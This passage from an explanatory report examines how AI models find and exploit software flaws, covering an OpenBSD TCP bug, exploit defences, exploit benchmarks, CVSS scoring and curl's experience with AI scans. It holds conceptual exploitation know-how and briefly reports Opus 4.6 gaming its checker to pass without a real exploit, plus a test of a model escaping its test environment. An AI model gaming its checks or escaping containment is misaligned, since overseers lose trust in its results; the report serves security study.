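The flaw is in how OpenBSD handles TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. TCP numbers the bytes that one computer sends to another, and the receiver acknowledges what has arrived. With an option called selective acknowledgement (SACK), the receiver can report separate ranges, for example that it has bytes 1–10 and 15–20, so the sender needs to resend only 11–14. When OpenBSD is the sender, it keeps a list of these missing ranges, or holes. If a new acknowledgement fills a hole, OpenBSD deletes that hole from the list. If an acknowledgement starts beyond the highest byte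 acknowledged so far, it reveals a new hole, which OpenBSD adds to the end of the list.

A single acknowledged range can crash OpenBSD if it both deletes the only hole in the list and adds a new one. OpenBSD then tries to attach the new hole to the deleted one and writes to an invalid address. In the example, the range has to start at or before byte 11 to delete the hole and after byte 20 to add a new one. No number meets both conditions, so the path looks unreachable.

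However, TCP's byte numbers are 32-bit integers that return to zero after about 4.3 billion, so OpenBSD has to work out which of two numbers comes earlier even when the count has wrapped around. It treats *a* as earlier than *b* if *a* − *b*, stored as a signed 32-bit integer, is negative. This is correct as long as the two numbers are less than 2³¹ apart, as they always are in legitimate traffic.

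A smaller example shows what happens otherwise. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 255, so a signed difference must lie between −128 and 127, and larger results wrap around to negative numbers. Suppose also that the range starts at 140. Since 140 − 11 is 129, which wraps to −127, the code treats 140 as coming before 11. Since 20 − 140 is −120, it also treats 20 as coming before 140. Both conditions are true, so the code on the supposedly impossible path runs.

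An attacker could supply such a number because OpenBSD checked that the end of the range was plausible but not the start. Carlini and colleagues note that the missing check is typically harmless by itself. OpenBSD (2026) fixed the flaw by adding the check and by confirming that a hole still exists before attaching a new one to it. A programmer had judged the path impossible and left a comment, still beside the repaired line, that the last hole is "not NULL", meaning that it exists.

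In *OpenBSD 7.9*, Plura doubts that the crash ever happened in practice and notes that OpenBSD filed the patch as a reliability fix. He is probably right about past crashes, since ordinary traffic doesn't contain numbers 2³¹ apart and random tests would seldom produce them. But an attacker chooses the number deliberately, so its rarity in normal use offers no protection. CISA's guidance warns about this under `Vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path`, telling authors not to assume a single path of execution because an attacker may be able to divert it.

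### What a missing proof of concept shows

A flaw is reachable if at least one input from outside gets to it, so a single working PoC proves reachability for the version and configuration tested. Failed attempts can't prove that a flaw is unreachable, because an untried input might still get to it. The path may be hidden, the agent weak or the search too short. A long search by a capable agent is some evidence that no path exists, particularly if the same agent finds paths in comparable programs known to have one, but a better agent might still succeed.

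Proving that a flaw is unreachable therefore takes an argument about the program, and some VEX labels are much harder to justify than others. A supplier can justify `Component_not_present` by listing what is in the product, and `Vulnerable_code_not_present` by inspecting the compiled code. The other three labels involve claims about everything an attacker might do, which can rest on unstated assumptions, such as that two byte numbers are always close together.

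The argument for the accounting program is short because the program checks the length immediately before its only call to the function. But the argument holds only for the version the supplier examined. If the next release also accepts records over the network and its developers forget to repeat the check there, the program will be as exposed as the web server, even though the library hasn't changed.

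## Does the exploit still work with real defences switched on?

The web server in the running example passes visitors' records straight to the library, so a stranger can make the function write past the end of its 64-byte buffer. In a test build, AddressSanitizer stops the program when this happens. The company's production server has no sanitizer, so the write goes ahead. What the attacker gains depends on the defences in the program and the operating system.

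### What each defence stops

Suppose the buffer is on the stack, the area of memory that holds the working data of running functions. The function's return address, which determines where the program continues when the function ends, is stored close to that data. A record long enough to overwrite the return address lets the attacker choose what the program does next.

The compiler puts a secret value, called a stack canary, between the buffer and the return address, and adds a check of that value at the end of the function. An overflow that reaches the return address also changes the canary, so the check fails and the program shuts down before the attacker can take over the server. Canaries don't help if the buffer is on the heap, the memory a program requests as it runs.

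Without non-executable memory, an attacker could put machine code in the record and point the overwritten address at it. Non-executable memory prevents this by making each region of memory writable or executable but not both, so the processor won't run anything that arrived as data. Attackers get around this by reusing fragments of the program's own code in an order the developers never intended. To do that they must know where the fragments are. ASLR randomises the addresses, so an attacker usually needs a second flaw that leaks one. KASLR is the same defence for the kernel, the core of the operating system.

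A process sandbox limits the damage an attacker can do after taking over a process. Browsers run the code from web pages in processes with few privileges, which normally can't open the user's documents or install software. An attacker who takes over such a process needs another flaw to escape the sandbox.

Operating systems also limit how much of the kernel an ordinary program can reach. Linux's user namespaces give a program some administrator-like powers inside a private environment, such as setting up its own network. Those powers let the program call kernel code it otherwise couldn't, so turning the feature off for ordinary users puts some kernel flaws out of their reach without fixing them.

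### Defences that cost time and defences that need a second flaw

Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that make exploitation tedious from those that put up a hard barrier, such as KASLR and non-executable memory. They expect the tedious kind to weaken, because language models can get through dull steps quickly and in many runs at once.

Mythos Preview repeatedly got past KASLR by adding another flaw that revealed where the kernel was, and in one case the kernel exposed an address by design. A defence like this is therefore a hard barrier only in the sense that persistence with a single flaw won't overcome it, and it holds only while the attacker lacks the extra flaw. Whether persistence is enough also depends on the bug. Some agents in ExploitGym, the benchmark of exploit writing, beat ASLR by overwriting only part of an address and guessing the few bits they couldn't predict, so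 for those bugs the defence only slowed them down.

Mythos Preview found a number of flaws in the Linux kernel that let an attacker write outside the bounds of its memory, and an attacker could trigger many of them over the network. After several thousand scans of the code, it hadn't turned any of these into a working remote exploit, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layered defences. It did much better as a local attacker, someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases it chained two, three or four flaws into an exploit that gave it full control. Local attacks probably worked better because a local attacker can run any program and search everything the kernel offers to programs for the second flaw it needs, whereas a remote attacker can only send data to whatever is listening.

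Thousands of failed scans are decent evidence that the defences held against this model and this amount of effort, but they don't show that a remote exploit is impossible.

To demonstrate the local exploits without endangering anyone, Carlini and colleagues also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable, tried to write an exploit for each, and succeeded with more than half. The two exploits that Anthropic published both need NET_ADMIN, the network-administration permission. Carlini and colleagues call this a non-default configuration that most hardened machines disable. They also expect that recompiling the kernel with different settings would break the published versions, so an attacker would have to adapt them to each target. Anthropic says it is reporting exploits of similar complexity that use previously unknown flaws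 and need no special permission. These would matter more than the published pair, but outsiders couldn't examine them when Anthropic made the claim.

In the FreeBSD flaw, by contrast, the expected canary was missing. The file-sharing service, NFS, copied up to 400 bytes from the network into a buffer with room for 96. FreeBSD's developers had compiled the kernel with an option that adds canaries only to functions containing character arrays, but this buffer was an array of integers. FreeBSD also doesn't randomise the kernel's address, so the attacker didn't need to leak it.

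The remaining work was tedious rather than hard. The attacker had to work out an identifier that the server expected and fit the attack into a space that was too small for it. Mythos Preview did both without human help. The finished exploit gave anyone who could reach the service complete control of the server without a password. An outside company had got the older Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

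### The same tasks with defences off and on

These cases don't show how often defences stop an exploit, but Wang and colleagues measured this in ExploitGym. They ran seven models on 898 known flaws with the standard defences off, then turned the defences on and reran the tasks that each model had solved. The defences were canaries and ASLR for ordinary programs, ASLR and the heap sandbox for V8, and KASLR and limits on user namespaces for the Linux kernel. The table gives the number of successes with the defences off and on.

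| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Four other models combined | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

With the defences on, Mythos Preview lost 71% of its successes and GPT-5.5 lost about 82%, while the four weakest models lost all of theirs. How well a defence works depends a lot on which model is attacking. Mythos Preview kept 17 of its 38 V8 exploits, compared with 3 of 27 for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 kept more of its kernel exploits. With ASLR and the sandboxes back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer run code by attacking the V8 bug whose original PoC crashed only a debug build.

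The drop may overstate the effect of the defences. Each result rests on one attempt, and a model that solved a hard task once might fail on a repeat even with nothing changed, so some of the lost successes may be bad luck. The two-hour limit may also exaggerate the effect. When the team gave Mythos Preview six hours with defences off, it was still solving new tasks at the end.

Lee and Brumley describe ExploitGym's ordinary programs as fuzz-harness targets. Even if an exploit beats ASLR on one of them, an attacker may have no way to get the input into a finished product.

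ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley's benchmark, uses the release build of V8 and keeps its defences on throughout. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) raises the number of bugs through which Mythos Preview ran code from 18 to 21 by adding a second set of runs. In those runs, the software prompted the model to keep going if it stopped early. In Lee and Brumley's tests, GPT-5.5 ran code through one bug, and only with OpenAI's scaffold. No other publicly available model ran code.

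Mythos Preview's success rate against a defended V8 is 44% in ExploitBench's basic runs and 9% in ExploitGym, where it solved 17 of 185 V8 tasks. The gap is due more to differences between the tests than to the model. ExploitBench took its bugs from a tracker of V8 exploits, and each carries a $10,000 reward from Google for the first person to submit a working attack. Many of ExploitGym's bugs came from automated fuzzing, and some may be impossible to exploit. ExploitBench also gave the model three tries and the patch that fixed each bug, which reveals where the mistake was. A percentage from either benchmark is a poor estimate of the chance that a newly found V8 bug would lead to an attack.

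Mythos Preview also wrote a more reliable exploit for a V8 bug from 2023. The public exploits for that bug worked only some of the time, while the new one worked almost every time. Cheng and colleagues point out that a real attacker may get only one attempt, because a failed exploit can crash the target and alert its owner. Most tests don't score reliability, so an exploit that works one time in ten still counts as a success if the model is allowed to keep trying.

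Newer models have scored higher. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the report on abilities and risks published with the model), Anthropic reports full code execution in 222 of 410 ExploitBench runs. These were repeated attempts on the same 41 bugs, and half of the runs used the extra prompting, so 222 isn't the number of bugs the model can exploit.

### The Firefox 147 test

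Like the V8 benchmarks, Anthropic's best-known browser test attacks a JavaScript engine, in this case Firefox's, outside the browser's process sandbox.

In *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) asked Opus 4.6 to exploit a set of flaws it had found in Firefox 147. They gave it about 350 attempts, with a variety of hints, and it succeeded twice. They had to tighten their checking program several times because the model kept finding ways to pass without a real exploit. They report that the exploit worked only in an environment without some of a modern browser's security features, and that it wasn't a "full-chain" exploit, which combines several flaws to escape the browser's sandbox.

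For the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic turned this into a standard test. The model received 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, with examples. It attacked the engine in a standalone shell, with a test harness that imitates the process in which Firefox handles web pages. The setup didn't include the process sandbox or other layers of defence. To succeed, the model had to read a secret file and copy it to another folder, which JavaScript in that shell can't normally do. Anthropic ran five trials per category, 250 in all. Each trial started from a crash in its category, but the model had to judge which of the bugs was worth developing into an exploit.

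Mythos Preview achieved full code execution in 181 trials (72.4%), compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.6. In 29 more trials, Mythos Preview gained partial control, meaning a crash in which it controlled values in the processor's registers, the small slots that hold the data being processed.

Almost all of the 181 successes relied on the same two easy bugs, whichever crash the trial had started from. Anthropic therefore repeated the test without crashes from those two bugs. *Firefox 147*, an outside summary of the charts in the system card, reports that Mythos Preview's rate of full code execution fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, while the share of trials with at least partial control barely changed, from 84.0% to 85.2%. Across both versions of the test, the model used four different bugs to run code.

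The lower figure is better for predicting what would happen with an arbitrary Firefox bug. The higher one still matters because attackers don't pick at random either. An attacker with 50 crashes to choose from needs only one that works, and Mythos Preview was very good at recognising it.

Neither figure is the probability that an attack on a Firefox user would succeed. Mozilla fixed the flaws in Firefox 148. On an unpatched copy, a malicious page using one of these exploits would first gain control of the process that handles web pages. In the real browser that process runs in a sandbox, so the last step of the test, copying a file from one folder to another, would normally fail. An attacker would need a separate flaw to escape the sandbox and reach the user's files. Control of the process alone can still do harm. Cheng and colleagues compare the equivalent in Chrome to taking over an entire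 tab, and Carlini and colleagues describe turning one browser exploit into an attack that lets one website read a visitor's data from another, such as a bank.

By September, Anthropic's newer models included Mythos 5.1, which wrote full exploits in 245 of 250 trials (98.0%), Mythos 5, which did so in 221 (88.4%), and Opus 5, in 131 (52.4%). The test set-up still has no process sandbox. If the same two bugs account for most of these successes too, the rise from 72.4% to 98.0% mainly means that newer models exploit those two easy bugs more reliably.

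### Getting out of the browser's sandbox

Carlini and colleagues also write that all the exploits in their post ran "on the fully hardened system, with all defenses enabled". Taken literally, that conflicts with their own footnote that the process sandbox was missing from the Firefox test. The sentence makes sense as a claim about their work on previously unknown flaws, which it introduces. The Firefox trials used flaws that Mozilla had already patched. The two published Linux exploits also began from known flaws, and needed a privilege that a hardened machine would usually withhold.

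Anthropic's claims about previously unknown flaws go well beyond the Firefox test. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in every major browser. In one case it combined four flaws into an exploit that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. They also describe a web page that lets an attacker write directly to the operating system's kernel once somebody visits it. Opus 4.6 couldn't build this kind of full chain.

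It is less clear how much of this the model did alone. Carlini and colleagues write that it found the initial flaws and built the first stage "fully autonomously", and that they "then worked with" it to add the sandbox escape and the final step into the kernel. Elsewhere in the post, they list a browser exploit with a sandbox escape among those the model wrote by itself, though the two passages may describe different exploits. None of the flaws had a patch when Anthropic wrote this, so it published only fingerprints of some of the files. The team notes that these prove the files existed but not what is in them. The claim has some weight because it comes from people who could run the exploits, but nobody else can check which defences were on until the files are published.

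Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how Mozilla used Mythos Preview and other models to find and fix an unprecedented number of hidden security bugs, including some sandbox escapes. According to PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found for years*, Mozilla let the model alter Firefox's source code when looking for escapes, but only code that runs inside the sandboxed process. This imitates an attacker who has already taken over that process, so the model didn't have to take it over first. One of the resulting bugs bypassed RLBox, a separate system that confines third-party libraries within a process.

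A sandbox escape found this way is only half of an attack because, as Mozilla notes, it needs a compromised process to start from. Combining it with the other half, a successful exploit from the Firefox 147 trials, requires both flaws to be present in the same release and both exploits to work in sequence. Readers who take either finding for a complete compromise will therefore overestimate the danger. But a browser maker that waits for a full chain before fixing anything leaves attackers needing only the other exploit.

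### Networks with nobody on guard

The defences discussed so far are built into software, but organisations also have monitoring tools and staff who can disconnect a machine when something looks wrong. Evaluators test attacks on whole networks in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to move from machine to machine towards a goal such as stealing data.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, runs several cyberattack simulations. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a new version of Mythos completed all of them. AISI has also cut its estimate of the doubling time for AI cyber capabilities, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, though AISI couldn't yet tell whether that was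 a lasting change or a single jump.

A successful attack on a simulated network is weaker evidence about a well-defended company if nobody in the simulation was trying to stop the intruder. Nobody was defending the networks that Anthropic's unnamed outside testers used to test Mythos Preview. Anthropic says these networks contained common real-world weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more. Anthropic limits its conclusion to small company networks with weak security, meaning no active defences, little monitoring and slow responses. A clumsy step that only slows the agent down in such a network could set off an alarm in a guarded one and get the agent locked out.

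The same model failed to finish a harder range that simulated operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. In a separate test of whether it could break out of its own test environment, it was good at using known flaws and configuration mistakes but found no new exploit when the environment was properly configured and had current patches. Its performance was still improving as testers allowed it more computation, so Anthropic treats both results as a lower bound on what it could do.

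## Why do finders and maintainers rate the same bug differently?

Suppose a tester reports the overflow in the 64-byte function and rates it critical, because some web server might pass strangers' records to it unchecked. The library's developers rate it low, because every program they know of checks the length first. Both sides agree that the function overflows, but they have different programs in mind, and the standard way of scoring severity allows either rating.

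### What a CVSS score measures

CVSS is a 0-to-10 severity scale owned by FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security incident response teams. Most published scores are Base scores, which an analyst produces by answering a fixed set of questions about the flaw. Some questions cover how hard the attack is: whether it works over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, whether a user has to do something, and how much effort it takes to get past defences such as ASLR. The rest cover harm to confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it correct) and availability (keeping the service running).

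The score can also change with Threat metrics, which record whether exploit code or real attacks exist, and Environmental metrics, which describe one organisation's own systems. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) leaves both to the people who use the software, because software makers and public databases typically supply only the Base score. If nobody fills them in, the calculation assumes the worst. A Base score therefore doesn't reflect how many people have the flawed feature switched on or whether any attacker has shown interest in it. FIRST stresses that the Base score measures severity, not risk, and acknowledges concerns that many Base scores are too high.

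Missing information also raises scores. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, gives a flaw 10.0 if the vendor provides no details. Adding information about the environment can have a much smaller effect. In one of FIRST's examples, a flaw in the MySQL database scores 5.1, and an organisation that keeps the server on a secure network away from the internet can lower that only to 4.9.

CVSS scores summarize expert opinion. For version 4.0, FIRST's committee sorted 15 million possible sets of answers into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups, and used their comparisons to rank the groups with the method used to rank chess players. Five of the committee's more than 30 members then marked where low, medium, high and critical should begin, and the committee averaged their answers.

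A new version can therefore reverse the ranking of two flaws. Suppose one flaw lets anyone on the internet read a server's administrator password, while another reveals it only to someone who already has an account on the machine. The second attacker can do more with the password because they are certain to have somewhere to enter it. Under version 3.1, FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) scores the remote flaw 7.5 and the local one 7.8. Under version 4.0, the remote flaw scores 8.8 and the local one 8.5.

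Small differences in a bug's score can matter to people who have never heard of the bug. The payment card industry adopted CVSS in its security standard in 2007, and merchants had to show that none of their systems had a flaw scoring 4.0 or more.

### Scoring the 64-byte function twice

A library's maker can't know how every program uses it, so FIRST tells analysts to assume the reasonable worst case and to state their assumptions. For a library that converts images, the analyst should assume that some program accepts images from strangers over a network and passes them to the library unchecked.

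By the same reasoning, an analyst scoring the 64-byte function should assume that a program like the web server passes it long records from strangers. The attack would then work over the network without an account or a user's help. If the tester has shown only a crash, the only serious harm is to availability. FIRST's examples of remote flaws with one serious harm score 7.5 under version 3.1 and 8.8 under version 4.0, both rated "high". FIRST also tells analysts to count only harm they are confident an attacker can achieve, so they shouldn't assume code execution just because the function writes out of bounds. A working exploit would justify a higher score.

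The accounting program scores 0. FIRST's guidance gives 0 to a program that contains a flawed library but never calls the faulty functions. The accounting program does call the faulty function, but its length check has the same effect because it blocks every long record. Without the check, the program would still score lower than the web server, because it reads records from files and FIRST treats flaws in reading a document as local even if the document came from the internet.

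The tester and the developers could therefore both follow FIRST's rules and publish scores of 8.8 and 0 for the same mistake in the same function. The scores do no harm as long as readers can see which program each describes, but they confuse readers when a scanner finds the library inside the accounting program and reports the library's score.

### Why curl gave up on CVSS

curl is a tool and a code library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. The project issues its own CVEs but doesn't attach CVSS scores to them. Its security team rates each vulnerability low, medium, high or critical.

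Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, explained the difference in January 2025 in *CVSS is dead to us*. The CVSS calculator tends to give any network product a fairly high score, and it doesn't account for whether a flaw affects only a few users or an unusual platform. Stenberg thinks the method might work for someone who knows exactly how people use a product, but nobody knows that about curl. Security scanners raise an alarm for any product with a CVE above a set score, and some companies have signed contracts that oblige them to deal with such alarms within a fixed number of days.

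The curl project refuses to score its flaws, but others score them anyway. In late 2024, CISA scored one of them, CVE-2024-11053, at 9.1, which is critical. curl's team had rated it low because it could cause harm only in special circumstances. Stenberg asked CISA to lower the score to 5.3. Within ninety minutes, CISA changed it to 3.4, which is low, without explaining why. The team considered publishing its own scores so that CISA wouldn't add any, but the calculator requires an answer to every question, and the team thought guessing came close to lying.

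Some readers defended CVSS in the comments. One argued that the Base score is only a starting point that each organisation is supposed to adjust. Another blamed CISA's scoring rather than CVSS itself. A commenter involved in FIRST's CVSS committee agreed that it's difficult to give one assessment that suits every platform. The two sides are closer than the post's title suggests, because Stenberg would also like every user or distributor to score flaws for their own situation, as FIRST recommends. They disagree about what to publish for the many people who will never do that.

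curl's four levels don't remove the uncertainty about how programs use the library. Stenberg accepts that the team can't take users' circumstances into account and rates flaws "from a pure curl point of view". But the team does ask how likely any real user is to meet the conditions for an attack, while FIRST's analysts assume a bad but plausible deployment. The gap between the two ratings is widest for flaws that need unusual conditions, and AI tools now report many of these.

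Some flaws don't meet even curl's lowest severity level. One reporter found that if a web address began with a dot, curl could accept the wrong certificate, the file that proves a website's identity. The internet's naming system doesn't allow such names, so an attacker would usually need some access to the victim's own machine. curl fixed the bug in December 2025 but refused to issue a CVE. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which settles such disputes, and in June 2026 MITRE agreed with curl that the bug wasn't a vulnerability. Stenberg argues that every curl CVE makes security teams around the world check and update their systems, and that a purely theoretical problem doesn't justify that work.

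### Two AI scans of curl

Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that by the spring of 2026 the curl team had more than one security report a day to rate, twice as many as in 2025, and that the reports' quality was higher than ever.

In May he received the results of a Mythos Preview scan of 178,000 lines of curl's code, which somebody with access to the model had run for him. The scan listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, the curl team accepted one and rated it low severity. Three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and one was an ordinary bug.

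According to the scan's notes on its method, copies of the model read files in parallel, and the main session then "confirmed" each candidate by inspecting the source code again, not by running it in a test environment. A second reading can catch a misread line but not a wrong idea of what the project promises its users. Running the code might not have caught the three false positives either, because a test could reproduce documented behaviour without showing a vulnerability.

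The second scan came from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that looks for security flaws in open-source projects. curl enrolled in late October, and on November 5 it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities with programs to reproduce them and, in many cases, suggested fixes. The scanner had rated 44 of them low and one medium. It also separately listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the curl team hadn't yet examined when Stenberg published the verdicts on the 45.

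| curl team's verdict | Mythos Preview, May | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug, or wrong | 3 | 4 |
| Total claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |

Curl's maintainers rated all five vulnerabilities they accepted in November low severity, including the one that the scanner had rated medium. They rejected four other reports outright. Three did not describe bugs, and the fourth recommended replacing correct code with code that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

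The team found a real problem in 41 of the 45 November reports (91%) but a vulnerability in only 5 (11%). The 91% matters to a maintainer deciding whether the reports are worth reading, and the 11% to someone counting the security holes the scanner found. Stenberg describes the reports as high in quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". In May the corresponding rates were 40% and 20%, so the later scan was better by one measure and worse by the other, although five findings are too few for a firm comparison.

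The scanner and the team rated severity similarly. The scanner put nearly everything on the lowest level of the scale, and the team moved 36 findings just below it. But that small difference determines whether a finding gets a CVE, and so whether the vulnerability count is 45 or 5. Reviewers hired by Anthropic have largely agreed with its model's severity ratings, but near the bottom of the scale a one-level disagreement can change the count a great deal.

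Some of the disagreement arises because curl had recently begun to raise its requirements for a low rating, so the team might have accepted some of the 36 a year earlier. About 43% of the reports curl received earlier in 2026 turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of the November batch. The published figures don't show how much of this increase is due to the scanner and how much to the stricter standard. The team could find out by re-rating an older batch under the new rules.

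Stenberg explains why curl raised its bar for vulnerabilities. The project can't ignore low-severity ones, because the CVE Program allows appeals and somebody else would then issue the CVE, but it can refuse those that won't hurt any user. AI models try combination after combination of curl's options, and many of the resulting reports involve a sequence that no real program is likely to use. In others, the fault occurs every time, so a developer whose program triggered it would notice at once.

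Overworked maintainers also have a reason to prefer low ratings, because each CVE means writing an advisory and working out which versions are affected. Finders have the opposite incentive, since a serious vulnerability earns more credit than a bug. Stenberg says it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. He also finds that both AI tools and people are bad at telling bugs from vulnerabilities. curl now discusses low- and medium-severity findings in public and will reconsider a rating if someone makes a convincing case.

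### What one finding in May said about Mythos

Stenberg concluded in May that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more flaws, or more advanced ones, than the AI tools curl had already used. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVEs. But he noted that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find, and that curl was only one project. He also thought AI tools generally were much better at finding security flaws than older code analysers.

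SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that many people in the security industry attributed the small number of findings to curl and not to the model. They argued that years of audits, including some by other AI tools, had left few major flaws to find. The scan's notes included a similar argument and a prediction that it would probably find nothing in the most heavily used parts of the code. Others were unconvinced. One commenter thought it highly improbable that Mythos had found the only remaining vulnerability, and Erik Cabetas of Include Security had heard of similar results from several organisations with access to the model.

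The commenter was right that there was more to find. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that curl's June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four medium and 14 low, including one that had been in the code since March 2001. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities for the year. Heavy testing may explain why Mythos found nothing severe in May, but it can't fully explain why only one vulnerability on its list was real. A single scan, run by someone else with unknown settings, is a poor measure of what the model could find with more time.

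In September, before curl had enrolled in OSS Scanner, Luna Tong of Anthropic used it to find a much more serious flaw. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and rated it high severity. Only two curl CVEs had received that rating since 2021. In October, Stenberg (2026) announced that the team had brought the next release forward because of this flaw, and that the release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, including this one.

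The flaw could let a malicious server run code on a machine that was uploading data to it. Tong supplied a container image that reproduces the problem. The curl team still decided against a critical rating because an attack would succeed only if several conditions held at once, some of which vary between Linux distributions and between applications that use curl. Stenberg expects most attempts would only crash the program. CVSS 4.0 scores also reflect such conditions, so its approach and curl's differ less than usual here.

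In the spring, he wrote that all the vulnerabilities found in curl in the last few years had been low or medium severity. The discovery made that statement out of date, but it doesn't settle whether he was right about Mythos, because he doesn't think Anthropic has said which model OSS Scanner uses.

### Why Firefox has so many more

Mozilla's experience with Mythos looks like the opposite of curl's. SecurityWeek reports that the model helped Mozilla find more than 270 vulnerabilities in Firefox, though Mozilla said elite human researchers could have found all of them.

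The curl and Mozilla counts differ partly in who did the rating. curl's team received five vulnerabilities that outsiders had already labelled as confirmed, and accepted one. Mozilla used the model itself, so the same organisation searched for the flaws and decided which to count. Its "more than 270" is therefore comparable to curl's one accepted finding, not to the five reported.

The two programs also face different attackers. A browser runs code from every website its user visits, so an attacker can write a page that performs operations in an order no honest developer would choose. With curl, the application's developer decides which options to use, and an attacker on the network usually controls only what the server sends back. Curl's team therefore has good reason to dismiss a report that depends on a bizarre sequence of operations, while Mozilla has less reason to do so because a malicious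 page can follow that sequence.

Mozilla also fixes flaws that are only part of an attack, such as sandbox escapes, so its total is not a count of complete attacks on Firefox users. The contrast with curl does not show that Firefox is 270 times less secure either, because the two projects differ in size, how they were searched for flaws and what they count.

### When minor flaws combine

Mozilla is willing to fix flaws that provide only part of an attack, which reflects a weakness in rating flaws one at a time. A flaw may deserve its low rating and still complete a serious attack when combined with others.

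FIRST designed CVSS to rate individual flaws, but it also gives advice on rating chains, using a hypothetical pair. Flaw A gives full control of a machine, but only to someone who already has an ordinary account on it. Flaw B lets a stranger on the internet run code on the machine if a user cooperates, but the code can do only limited harm. An analyst who looked at each flaw separately would consider B fairly minor and assume that strangers can't use A. But a stranger could get in through B and then use A to take full control. To rate the chain, FIRST combines the easier access of B with the greater harm of A, and asks the analyst to list both flaws and their separate scores alongside the result. This is only guidance, and nobody will publish a combined rating until someone notices that the flaws can be combined.

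A flaw that only leaks an address does little damage by itself, so a maintainer could reasonably rate it low. But to an attacker who has the rest of the exploit, it is as valuable as the flaw that corrupts memory. AI agents may notice such combinations more often, as Mythos Preview did when it chained flaws in Linux.

Rating every small flaw by the worst chain it might join would make almost everything serious, and the ratings would no longer help anyone decide what to fix first. Most small flaws never become part of an attack, because chained flaws have to exist in the same deployment and using one has to put the attacker in a position to use the next. A bug that requires a combination of options no program uses can't be part of a chain. curl's record gives some support to its low ratings. When SecurityWeek wrote about the May scan, there were no public reports of attacks using any of the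 188 CVEs curl had published. But that record comes mostly from a time when building a chain took a skilled person a long time, and it covers only bugs that received a CVE.

A low rating at curl seldom means that a bug stays in the code. The team set out to fix all 41 real problems from the November batch, and 11 were still waiting when Stenberg wrote about it. The rating matters more to people who run older copies. Stenberg describes a large US power infrastructure company whose scanner had flagged an old copy of curl's library on a Windows machine for publicly known vulnerabilities. The company asked him to update it, but only whoever had built that copy could safely do so. Such scanners look for CVEs, so they would miss a bug that curl had fixed without issuing one. The company would get no warning that its copy still had the bug, but an attacker who needed one more bug to complete an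 exploit chain could find the fix in curl's public code.

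## Should a bug seen only in a harness be reported as a vulnerability?

The tester who overflowed the 64-byte function has a crash and a sanitizer report, but no program in which an attacker could cause the same overflow. If the documentation allows records of any length, the harness used the function correctly and the function is broken. Few developers would mind being told that, but they may well object to calling the bug a vulnerability, because that word often brings a disclosure deadline, a CVE and a round of urgent updates, whereas an ordinary bug can wait its turn.

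### Why finders don't wait for a complete attack

Attackers can find a path to the bug that the report doesn't show. A tester with fifty crashes may spend an hour on each, while an attacker can spend a month on one, searching for a program that passes long records to the function. People who know the code well can also be wrong about what is impossible, as the OpenBSD programmer was.

Maintainers are in a poor position to rule out a path from attacker input to a bug. Even Stenberg, a sharp critic of inflated reports, concedes this about curl. The developers of a popular library may say that every program they know of checks the length first, but they know of only a small fraction of the programs that use it.

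Publication also warns the people who ship copies of the library. Willis (2025), of Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, uses "upstream patch gap" for the time between the original developers fixing a flaw and other companies adopting the fix in products that include the code. Users are safe only once they have installed the finished update. If the library's developers fix the overflow as an ordinary bug, the company with the web server has no particular reason to take the new release, and its scanner won't flag the old one.

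### What a doubtful report costs

Maintainers answer that reporting such a bug takes much less work than responding to the report. A tester can always say that some program might pass long records, and no developer can show that none does. Much of the dispute is therefore about who must investigate when nobody knows whether such a program exists, and volunteers usually end up doing it. In *Scrutinize our assessments* and other posts on his blog, Stenberg contrasts an almost unlimited supply of researchers with the few overloaded people who must deal with their reports.

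A CVE also creates work for downstream security teams, which is why the curl project won't issue one for a purely theoretical problem. When those teams spend time on a flaw that no attacker can use, they have less time for exploitable ones.

Maintainers also claim the right to decide what their software promises. If the documentation limits records to 64 bytes, they can argue that the caller must check the length. This argument is strong if the project documented the rule before it received the report, and much weaker otherwise. But the rule doesn't protect users of programs that ignore it. If dozens of programs do, it may be worth adding a length check to the function even though it behaves as documented.

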